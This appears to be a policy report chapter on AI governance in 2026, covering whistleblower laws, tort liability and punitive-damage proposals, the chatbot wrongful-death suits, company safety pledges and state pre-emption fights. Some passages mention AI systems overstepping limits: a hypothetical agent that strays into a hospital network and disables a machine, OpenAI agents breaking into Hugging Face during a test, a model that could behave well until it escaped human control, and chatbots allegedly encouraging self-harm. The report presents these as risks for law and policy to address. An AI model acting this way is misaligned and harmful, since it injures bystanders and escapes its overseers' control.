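Since 2 August 2026 the EU's existing Whistleblower Directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act. It protects employees, former employees, contractors, shareholders and job applicants who had reasonable grounds to believe their report was true. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal channel, but staff can go straight to an authority. If the employer then punishes them, it must prove that it had a reason other than the report.

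The directive covers breaches of EU law, and the AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks, so the gap is much smaller in practice than under American law. A developer that released the engineer's model without dealing with the biological danger would probably be breaking the Act.

In November 2025 the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, opened an online channel for whistleblowers. They can report anonymously in any official EU language and receive updates through an encrypted inbox. For the channel's first eight months, however, they could not count on the directive's protection against retaliation when reporting breaches of the AI Act. Someone employed in San Francisco can use the channel but may struggle to enforce European employment rights against an American employer.

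| Rule | Who is protected | Must the danger break a law? | Position in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's general rule | Any employee | Yes | In force |
| SB 53 | Employees who work on critical safety risks | No, if the risk is catastrophic | In force |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Employees, former employees and contractors | No | Pending in the Senate |
| EU directive, applied to the AI Act | Anyone who learned of the breach through work | Yes, but the Act covers systemic risks | In force |

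### Company policies and what staff have done

Companies began making some of these promises after the events of 2024. That July, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained non-disparagement clauses, and said it would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns. Its October 2024 safety framework promised not to use such clauses to stop anyone from raising those concerns publicly. Staff could also report breaches of the framework anonymously, with protection from retaliation.

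OpenAI published a policy that bans retaliation and describes its hotline. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, found that no other leading developer had published its full whistleblowing policy. Publishing the policy lets former staff and outsiders check whether a company followed its own procedure.

The EU's Code of Practice, which most of the leading American developers signed in 2025, encourages the same habits. Its examples of a healthy risk culture include publishing a whistleblower policy and not retaliating against people who tell the authorities about systemic risks. These are only examples, so a signatory could show that its culture is healthy in other ways. Still, the Code shows that a voluntary text can easily mention whistleblowers.

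It is harder to say whether the new channels work. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote publicly that his former employers were "gambling with our lives". Later that month, according to Lau and colleagues, the New York Times reported that OpenAI staff had warned executives that the company supervised its model tests poorly, and that the executives had dismissed the warnings to avoid delaying releases. If the report is right, staff could raise concerns but could not get executives to act on them. An internal channel solves that problem only if it reaches directors or a regulator willing to overrule management.

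Going to the authorities can also be risky. *Grassley Probes Meta on Disclosures Alleging Company Disregarded Child Safety Risks* (2026), from Senator Grassley's office, describes six Meta employees who gave Congress information about child safety for a hearing in September 2025. Two testified publicly and four stayed anonymous. In July 2026 Grassley's office received a letter alleging that Meta had since dismissed two of the anonymous employees, both with excellent performance reviews. Grassley asked Meta to respond to the allegation, which was unproven. The case does not concern frontier models, but Meta staff who work on them may draw conclusions from it.

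Some official figures should come from California, where the attorney general must publish an anonymised summary of reports from covered employees every year from 2027.

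## Liability, which only legislatures and courts can impose

Existing law already makes companies pay for some of the harm they cause, and a test result that managers ignored can become evidence in a lawsuit if an AI model later hurts somebody. Several 2023 proposals would have made companies' liability for AI stricter or clearer. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues asked governments to hold frontier developers legally accountable for harms they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented. Senators Blumenthal and Hawley wanted injured people to be able to sue AI companies directly.

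### Three ways to sue over one accident

Suppose a small business tells an AI agent to tidy up its computer systems. The agent strays into a hospital's network and switches off a machine, injuring a patient. She has no contract with the agent's developer, so she would rely on tort law, under which people can claim compensation for many kinds of harm without a contract. She might bring any of three claims:

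- Negligence: she must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused her injury.
- Strict liability: the developer must pay even if it was careful, but she still has to show that its agent caused the injury. American courts apply this rule to "abnormally dangerous" activities. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger.
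- Product liability: she must show that the agent was a defective product, because of its design or a missing warning. Lawyers often call this liability strict, but in many American states a design claim depends on whether a safer design was feasible, which is close to asking whether the developer was careless.

While good practice is unsettled, the patient might argue that the developer should have tested the agent for break-ins, and the developer might reply that no reliable test existed. The developer also holds the test records, and the patient would probably need an expert to interpret them.

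Even if the developer skipped an obvious test, the plaintiff has to show that the test would probably have revealed the problem. The developer can blame the business for its loose instructions, or the hospital for not fixing a known security hole.

### The chatbot cases

The best-known American lawsuits concern chatbots and distressed users. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February after becoming deeply attached to a chatbot on Character.AI's app, which lets people talk to invented characters.

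In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed. Character.AI had argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' output, but Conway was not prepared to treat the output as speech at that stage. She allowed product liability claims about the app's design, such as its lack of age checks, rather than the ideas in the conversations. She also let claims against Google proceed, because Garcia had plausibly alleged that Google supplied a component of the product.

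In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle her case and four others, so no jury decided whether the chatbot was defective or had caused the boy's death. The settlement terms were not immediately available (Duffy, 2026, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). Conway's ruling is useful mainly as a guide to which claims a court may be willing to hear.

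The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025 for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). They argued that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, and that OpenAI used technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. If so, a safer design may have been feasible. OpenAI replied that November that ChatGPT had urged Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken its terms of use.

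In February 2026 a California judge agreed to coordinate *Raine* with 11 other cases and paused them all until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) noted that four of the eight cases described in the motion for coordination relied on negligence per se. Under this doctrine, breaking a safety law can itself count as carelessness. Laws such as SB 53 might eventually help claimants this way, but courts would first have to decide whether legislators meant those laws to protect the person suing.

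More families have since sued OpenAI. Their cases were still pending on 1 December 2026, when KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described the families as learning whether the law could hold the company responsible.

Other suits involve victims who were not using the chatbot. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself in August 2025, after ChatGPT had allegedly fed his delusions. Both estates sued OpenAI, and in April 2026 a federal judge let his estate's case continue alongside the state case over his mother's death. According to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, the judge reasoned that encouraging self-harm and encouraging harm to others are not necessarily the same issue. In November 2026, OpenAI asked a court in Florida to dismiss claims over a mass shooting at Florida State University,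 arguing that established law does not recognise them (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

Chat logs show these claimants what the product did in unusual detail, but not what the user would have done without it. The victims of a biological attack might not even know which model the attacker used, or whether it gave him any information he could not have found in a library.

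### Pricing a catastrophe that no company could pay for

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has made the best-known case for using liability to reduce catastrophic risk. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argued that most of the expected harm from AI would come from disasters too large to compensate. He also pointed out in Noema magazine that a company has no financial reason to care how much worse a disaster gets once the damages are enough to exhaust its insurance and bankrupt it.

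A release with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in harm has an expected harm of $100 million, so removing the risk would be worth any cost below that. But a company worth $50 billion can lose at most $50 billion, so its own expected loss is only $5 million. On purely financial grounds, it would refuse to spend $20 million on a precaution that removed the risk entirely.

Weil would make the company pay earlier, after a smaller accident that it can afford. On top of compensation for that accident, the court would award punitive damages to reflect the catastrophe that the same conduct might have caused. Suppose the release also has a 1 in 100 chance of causing such a near miss. The award then has to satisfy:

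0.01 × award = $100 million

The answer is $10 billion. Before the release, the company's expected payment is then $100 million, equal to the expected catastrophic harm, so the $20 million precaution is now well worth its cost.

The calculation works with these numbers, but the required award rises quickly as near misses become rarer:

| Chance of a near miss | Award needed | Could a company worth $50 billion pay it? |
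| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10 | $1 billion | Yes |
| 1 in 100 | $10 billion | Yes |
| 1 in 1,000 | $100 billion | No |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1 trillion | No |

Weil has acknowledged that his scheme can deter large incidents only if they are associated with smaller, more likely ones. A model that behaved well until it could permanently escape human control might give nobody a reason to sue beforehand.

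A company might also prevent near misses without making a catastrophe less likely. If it cut the chance of a near miss from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 by blocking the clumsiest attackers, its expected payment would fall from $100 million to $10 million, even if skilled attackers were as dangerous as before. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil agreed that this was a potential problem and said the formula should give heavy weight to how closely the small harm and the catastrophic risk are correlated. That is sensible, but the court would have to estimate the correlation too.

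The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked a real company during a test, may be the kind of accident Weil had in mind. The losses were small enough for OpenAI to pay, but a similar failure of control in a more capable model could be much worse. A court applying his formula would have to decide how likely such a failure is and how much more harm it would do.

American law would have to change before a court could do this reliably. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's summary of his argument, says current law falls short because claimants must prove negligence and punitive damages are hard to obtain. Courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. In 2003 the Supreme Court also wrote that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. A $10 billion award for a near miss that did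 $50 million of damage would be 200 times the compensation. However, in 1993 the court had upheld an award of 526 times the actual damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more harm. Weil's proposal might therefore survive a constitutional challenge, but it would be much safer if a statute supported it.

### Judges, bankrupt companies and open models

Weil's formula depends on a probability that nobody knows. If a jury put the chance of catastrophe at 1 in a million instead of 1 in 10,000, the award would fall from $10 billion to $100 million. Jurors also see the case after an accident, when the danger may look more obvious than it did before the release.

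Officials who write safety standards have as much difficulty judging these risks as courts do, but they have specialist staff and can revise a rule as evidence accumulates. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued in 2024 that tort law should mostly be a "gap-filler" until proper regulation arrived. Weil replied in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that liability directly addresses the central problem of developers creating risks for other people. Liability has an advantage where regulators know less than companies, because it rewards any precaution that works, including ones no official has thought of. But it works only if the company expects to be caught and to have money left to pay.

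Character.AI's bankruptcy shows how quickly settlement money can become uncertain. The company filed for protection from its creditors on 12 October 2026. It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month and put its assets and its liabilities at $50 million to $100 million each, according to Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy*. F-NEWS's *Character.AI ist insolvent*, citing Reuters, reported that the settlements with the families were neither final nor paid.

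In December Character.ai proposed to sell its app and business for $24.7 million in cash and to license technology to Disney for another $20 million. A judge still had to approve both deals at a hearing set for 7 December, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. Of the company's 86 employees, 66 had moved to Disney, which was expected to pay them $180 million over three years, according to Realtid's *Disney tog 66 av 86 anställda*. Creditors have no claim on that money merely because the former employer owes them. The judge did not approve the legal releases that Disney and the former staff had negotiated, so claims against them may still be possible.

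The lawsuits were only one cause of the bankruptcy, since the company also spent heavily on computing and staff. The families may still recover money from Google, which can afford to pay. Even so, a few private claims and state investigations were enough to put compensation in doubt at a company whose app had about 12 million active users.

Compulsory insurance is the usual remedy for defendants who cannot pay. Weil wants insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard College (2026), which hosted a talk by him that February. An insurer that might have to pay $10 billion would have good reason to inspect a developer's safety work and charge careless companies more. In the American nuclear industry, each operator buys private insurance, and after a serious accident all operators contribute to a shared fund, which brings the total to about $16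 billion. The law caps the industry's liability at that amount, so the system does not fully cover the largest disasters.

However, insurers may not want to cover frontier AI. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several large insurers had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from ordinary business policies. If insurance were compulsory and nobody would sell it, developers could not lawfully release their models. The effect would be much like a regulator refusing a licence, except that private companies would make the decision. Supporters might say that a model nobody will insure should stay off the market. Opponents could reply that insurers sometimes refuse because they lack data, even when the risk is small.

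Developers of open models have particular reason to worry about strict liability, because they cannot recall downloaded weights and many earn nothing from them. One expensive claim might lead a university to stop publishing models. Weil's approach would make harmless models cheap to insure and dangerous ones expensive, as intended. But even a small premium could deter a group with no revenue, so an exemption for weak, non-commercial models would be reasonable.

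### What a company could have agreed to pay

A company can accept liability that the law does not impose. After the tanker Torrey Canyon ran aground off Cornwall in 1967, for example, seven oil companies drew up TOVALOP, an agreement under which tanker owners took on responsibility for clean-up costs up to a limit. It took effect in 1969, six years before an international treaty on the subject.

AI companies made narrower promises of the same type in 2023, called indemnities, to cover their customers' legal losses. That September Microsoft promised to defend paying customers against copyright claims over the output of its Copilot assistants, and to pay if they lost. Google and OpenAI offered their own versions by November.

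In Washington or Seoul, the companies could have promised a similar indemnity to businesses that used their models and were sued by injured third parties. They could have bought insurance up to a stated amount, or paid into a shared fund that could have compensated the patient in the hospital example without a new law. They could also have agreed not to use contracts to avoid responsibility for serious injuries.

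Only legislatures and courts can create new rights to sue, but the companies could still have offered to pay for harm. Bargaining better explains why they did not. Copyright indemnities helped them sell their products, while a promise to compensate strangers would have cost money and attracted few customers. The tanker owners acted after a notorious disaster, while governments were preparing a treaty. AI companies faced no comparable pressure in July 2023, and nothing public shows that officials asked them for a compensation fund.

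### When a promise becomes evidence

The White House commitments created some legal risk for the companies that signed, since the FTC can act against companies that mislead consumers. The agency had already said it would watch generative AI companies' public statements carefully, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*. State attorneys general enforce similar laws and were using them by 2026.

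On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight states, including Arizona and West Virginia, each sued OpenAI in their own state courts. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), they mainly accused it of making unfounded claims about safety. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) notes that the states did not wait for federal AI rules. They relied largely on consumer law, so they could argue about what OpenAI had told the public without first establishing a new standard of care for AI developers.

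The states' evidence includes an unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research. This is probably OpenAI's promise in July 2023, the same month as the White House commitments, to use 20% of the compute it had secured by then for work on controlling superintelligent AI. An attorney general can check that figure against OpenAI's records, but the White House commitment to prioritise research included no figure.

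A public standard can also help people suing for negligence or over a defective product. The parents of Bowen Wan, an epilepsy patient who died in February 2026, allege that ChatGPT coached her off her medication. They rely partly on OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how models should behave. The spec made refusing to reproduce copyrighted text a firm rule but gave less authority to its guidance on medical advice, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. The parents argue that OpenAI therefore knew how to build the safeguard their daughter needed, but their allegations are unproven.

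Companies' lawyers probably considered this risk while negotiating the pledges, and vague wording would have reduced it. But no public draft shows a lawyer replacing a firm promise with a vague one, and some of the vagueness probably came from getting several companies with different products to sign one text. The companies also accepted a few promises that outsiders can check, including publishing reports on new models.

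Laws that enforce a company's own promises can make this problem worse. Under SB 53, a large developer can face a penalty for not following its safety framework, so it has a reason to promise less in the framework. A legislature can limit that effect by specifying what every framework must contain.

### Europe's withdrawn directive and its replacement

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022, before ChatGPT was released. The directive would have helped people who sued over a developer's or user's fault. A court could have ordered a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk AI system. If the claimant proved a relevant fault and met certain other conditions, the court could have presumed that this fault had caused the system's harmful output. The company could then have tried to rebut this presumption.

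The presumption would have dealt with one of the hardest parts of the injured patient's case, though she would still have had to show that the output had harmed her. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and did so later that year. Industry groups had argued that the directive was unnecessary given the EU's other new rules.

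One of those rules, the new Product Liability Directive, covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 law and explicitly counts software, including AI, as a product. A person can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property or the loss of personal data. They must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the developer was careless.

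The directive eases the claimant's burden of proof in some of the ways the withdrawn proposal would have. If a company refuses a court order to disclose relevant evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective. The same applies if the claimant shows that the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of injury the claimant suffered. When technical complexity makes a defect or its causal link to the injury excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume either or both if the claimant shows that they are likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

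In the hospital example, the patient could sue the developer in Europe under these rules. The hospital could not recover its lost income, because only individuals can claim. The directive also does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Developers can escape liability if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, unless a country has removed that defence. This defence may matter for frontier models, whose dangerous abilities can surprise everyone.

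The two directives had different histories, so losing the first does not mean Europe abandoned liability for AI. But it leaves a gap, because claims that depend on fault, such as a business suing over a financial loss, remain under each country's own law.

### American bills to extend liability and to limit it

SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid critical harms. Only the state attorney general could have sued under the bill's main safety provisions. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or created an imminent threat to public safety, a court could have fined the developer up to 10% of the cost of the compute used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. The bill also allowed damages, including punitive damages, but did not adopt strict liability.

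California later made a smaller change. Since 1 January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself by saying that the system acted autonomously. The developer in the hospital example could still argue that it was careful or that something else caused the injury.

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers in federal court over defective designs or inadequate warnings. The Justice Department and state attorneys general could sue too. The bill would also stop developers from using contracts to waive users' rights. It will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it.

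Other bills would reduce developers' liability. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from June 2025, covers AI tools used by professionals such as doctors and lawyers. A developer would be immune from many civil claims over a professional's use of its tool if it published the model's specifications and documented its limitations. It would lose this immunity if it acted recklessly. An early version of SB 813 in California would have given developers a defence against some injury claims if an approved private body had certified their models.

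There is a reasonable case for such an exchange. Participants in the May 2023 workshop worried that fear of liability discouraged companies from disclosing risks, and a limited shield might make them more candid. The public would benefit more if the certificate required a serious independent audit than if a company could earn the shield with a document it wrote itself.

SB 3444, a 2026 Illinois bill, would have protected frontier developers from liability for disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did at least $1 billion in property damage. To qualify, a developer had only to publish safety and transparency reports and not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The bill would therefore have protected developers who were merely careless, in the cases where Weil thinks companies already have too little reason for caution. Companies that had signed in Seoul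 had already promised to publish much of what the bill asked for. OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it.

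## Whether the pledges prepared the way for law or took its place

In 2023 Ee and O'Brien wondered whether the White House commitments would be "a building block for or a blocker to regulation of AI". The pledges would be a building block if companies tried out safety practices and legislators later made some of them compulsory. They would block regulation if they took pressure off legislators, who could point to what the companies had already agreed to do. A pledge could also do both, by supplying the wording of a law and delaying its passage.

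Companies' compliance matters whether the pledges prepared the way for law or took its place. A practice that few companies adopt is a poor test of a possible legal requirement and a weak reason not to legislate.

### How well companies kept the White House promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 signatories on the eight commitments, which they split into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company reports its model's limitations. They looked for evidence in what the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024. Two researchers independently scored each company on every indicator. They agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

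The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80%. Apple scored lowest with 13.3%, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and the eight that joined in September averaged 44.6%.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero and only Anthropic disclosed an insider-risk programme. Wang and colleagues give the average for this commitment as 17% in their abstract and 22.9% in their results. The lower figure must be correct, because no company scored above 66.7%, so with 11 zeros the average cannot exceed 21%. The next lowest score was 34.4%, for bounties for outsiders who report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government. The highest score, 92.2% for watermarking, is partly an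 artefact, since companies that made no audio or image models mostly got full marks automatically.

A zero in this study means the researchers found no public proof. The companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, and they have a legitimate reason not to describe their security in detail. Elsewhere the scoring was generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The 53.3% figure therefore reflects public evidence and may understate or overstate what the companies did.

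The study also doesn't show whether the pledges changed anyone's behaviour, since a company could score well by carrying on as before. Partly to address this, Wang and colleagues recommended that signatories of future pledges report after six months on what they had done. They also wanted more precise promises, because vague wording was a main source of disagreement among the scorers. Pledges can serve as a trial run for law only if they produce results that people can read, and there were hardly any for promises such as "advancing privacy".

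### Who published a framework after Seoul

The promise to publish a safety framework is much easier to check. The deadline was the French summit in February 2025. METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, keeps a list called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which in December 2025 showed frameworks from 12 of the 20 companies that had by then signed the Seoul commitments. Six had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also counts these two as failures, for a total of eight, including all three Chinese signatories.

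Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before the Seoul summit, and *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI regulation, says the Seoul commitments drew inspiration from them. The other nine companies published theirs afterwards. Those later frameworks are probably the best evidence that any of the pledges changed what companies did, though some of the nine would have needed a similar document for the EU's AI Act anyway.

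The contents of the frameworks are less impressive. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the 12 against 65 weighted criteria on how companies identify, analyse, treat and govern risk. Scores were low, which the researchers thought might be natural in a field much younger than aviation or nuclear power. But they also found the commitments so vague that outsiders would struggle to predict a company's decisions or tell whether it had kept its word.

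### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, was the first framework of its kind. In it, Anthropic pledged to pause if a model reached a dangerous level of capability before the matching safeguards were ready. The company dropped that pledge on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- Its tests had not produced clear answers. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. Slower laboratory studies finished after more powerful models had come out.
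- Governments had acted slowly, and the political climate had turned towards competitiveness and growth.
- Some safeguards were beyond any single company. A RAND report had found that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

A collective action problem underlies these, and Williams and Freund describe it more fully in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. If Anthropic paused and its rivals did not, less careful developers might take the lead. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because admitting it would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

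Anthropic's pledge had been weaker than it looked. The 2023 version let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". The second version, from October 2024, let it do so if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. According to Williams and Freund, many people still thought the pledge was binding and Anthropic did not correct them.

Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had. It now promises to report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside review in limited circumstances, and to adopt stronger protections if competitors do or if it has a clear lead. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favorably, because they thought an honest policy was better than a promise the company would not keep. They still worried that other companies would use it as an excuse, and they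 argued that if the problem is collective action, Anthropic should have been pushing harder for regulation. By July the company had revised the policy four more times, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

The February change is hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise to halt a model whose risks stay above the company's thresholds. Anthropic gave its reasons, as the Seoul text requires when a company's approach evolves. It is doubtful that this clause allows a company to abandon the central promise, but nobody is responsible for deciding whether it does.

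The company that had gone furthest concluded that it could not restrain itself alone, whereas a law could have bound all its competitors too. This is strong evidence against relying on pledges for anything expensive.

### What legislators took from the promises

The main evidence that the pledges prepared the way for law comes from safety frameworks. Anthropic says its policy and others like it helped inform California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice, all of which expect developers to write frameworks. The company has an interest in saying so, but Williams and Freund agree. So does the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, who was otherwise critical of the February change. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, cites lawyers who thought the federal House draft of June 2026 drew in turn on the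 laws of California, New York and Illinois.

SB 53 comes closest to building explicitly on a promise. In its opening findings, the California legislature noted that major developers had already voluntarily made safety frameworks an industry practice, but that not all of them reported consistently enough to protect the public, so it made reporting mandatory. But the law does not require anyone to keep a promise made in Washington or Seoul. SB 53 did not prevent Anthropic from dropping the pause, because the company meets its legal duties through a separate compliance document.

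Proposals could become law without the companies promising them first. Compute thresholds, incident reports and whistleblower protection were in neither set of company promises, and all three are now law in California. A promise also did not guarantee a law. The Seoul text included a promise to halt a dangerous model, but no American state has made that a duty. The nearest thing is in the EU's Code, whose signatories agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable.

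Audits would probably have gained the most from a pledge, since demand helps to create auditors. Williams and Freund made that point in 2026, when Anthropic was still arguing that wider outside review was not feasible for lack of well-established organisations to do it. A pledge in July 2023 would have given auditors more than two years of practice by then. It might also have protected whistleblowers sooner, since staff in California waited until January 2026 for a law.

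But an audit pledge in 2023 might also have weakened later laws. Companies set their own thresholds in the Seoul frameworks, and SB 53 lets them do the same. If they had promised audits on their own terms, choosing both the auditor and the questions, legislators might have copied those terms too. Illinois wrote its audit law without such a pledge to copy and included rules on conflicts of interest.

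### Britain's missing bill

Britain is the hardest case to reconcile with the view that the pledges were building blocks for law. In July 2024 the new Labour government said in the King's Speech, which sets out its plans for Parliament, that it would seek to establish "the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models. Computer Weekly's opinion piece *The upcoming King's Speech* complained in March 2026 that 20 months had passed without a bill or a consultation.

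Meanwhile, the government had a voluntary arrangement that worked reasonably well. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were giving the AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) early access to their models. In August 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said ministers would consider regulation if this framework no longer protected the public, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow If Tech Giants Fail Voluntary Safety*. The sceptics had feared almost exactly this, that legislation would come only after voluntary commitments had failed.

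In October the UK's AI minister took a firmer line, saying "We will legislate wherever necessary" in a speech reported in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI*. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, replied that the announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". The government did propose a power that month, in a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, wrote that the clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products.

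A dedicated UK bill on AI is still some way off. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs that international principles should come first, and proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the G20 summit in November 2027. He conceded that the cyber bill did not fully deal with AI. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) found no timetable for anything else. Burnham's proposed safeguards include incident reporting and independent assessment of how companies manage risk, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Researchers had asked for both in 2023. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* gave a backbencher's bill to prohibit superintelligence little chance without government support.

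Voluntary access to models made it easier for Britain to wait to legislate, but may not have been the main reason it waited. The government also wanted investment from AI companies and saw them as a source of growth. South Korea, which co-hosted the Seoul summit with Britain, announced the same promises and still passed its AI Basic Act within seven months.

### The attempts to override state law

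Congress has not passed a frontier AI law either. Since 2025, much of the argument in Washington has been about pre-emption, where federal law displaces state law on the same subject. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

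| Date | Attempt to override state laws | Outcome by December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 2025 | A ten-year moratorium in a budget bill | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| December 2025 | Proposed language for the annual defence bill | Negotiators left it out |
| December 2025 | Executive Order 14365, which set up a task force to sue states and threatened to withhold broadband money | Still in place, but an order cannot repeal a state law |
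| March 2026 | A White House framework for legislation | No statute |
| June 2026 | A three-year freeze in the draft Great American AI Act | The sponsors split up the draft |
| July 2026 | A proposed Federal Trade Commission statement that federal rules override conflicting state laws | A proposal whose legal basis critics dispute |
| July 2026 | A clause in the FRONTIER Act against new state duties on transparency, audits and incident reports | A sponsor is rewriting it to spare stronger state laws |

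As of December 2026, no federal statute overrides the frontier laws of California, New York or Illinois, but pressure on the states has had some effect. Colorado replaced its broad 2024 AI law with a milder one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In Utah, Doug Fiefia's frontier bill failed after the White House objected. He then joined lawmakers from 42 states in signing a letter against the three-year freeze, Broadband Breakfast reported.

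Opponents of state AI laws mostly relied on arguments other than the pledges, which suggests that the pledges were not blocking regulation. In WTOP News' *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026), David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, blamed a "growing patchwork of 50 different state regulatory regimes" for endangering America's lead. CCIA argued that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, an estimate that depends on its own assumptions about how fast businesses would adopt AI.

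The June draft suggests that promises had lost their value in bargaining. In return for the freeze, the largest developers would have had to publish safety frameworks, hire licensed auditors every six months and face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Both the freeze and these duties would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

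### What the companies asked for

Since signing the pledges, companies have often opposed particular bills, but not legislation in general. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024. In May 2026 the trade group CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto SB 5, a broad AI bill, warning of a "fragmented regulatory environment", but he signed it. Policy analysts said that month that major technology firms were increasingly lobbying Congress for a single national standard, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026). Two more trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the June draft.

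By autumn 2026 the largest developers were asking for binding rules. Reuters reported on 9 September that OpenAI was pushing for mandatory national safety regulation. A week later, according to Saxena, Representative Sam Liccardo, whose district includes much of Silicon Valley, said that both large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure, transparency and third-party audits. In November Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed principles for legislation that included audits, independent evaluators and measures to manage the pace of development.

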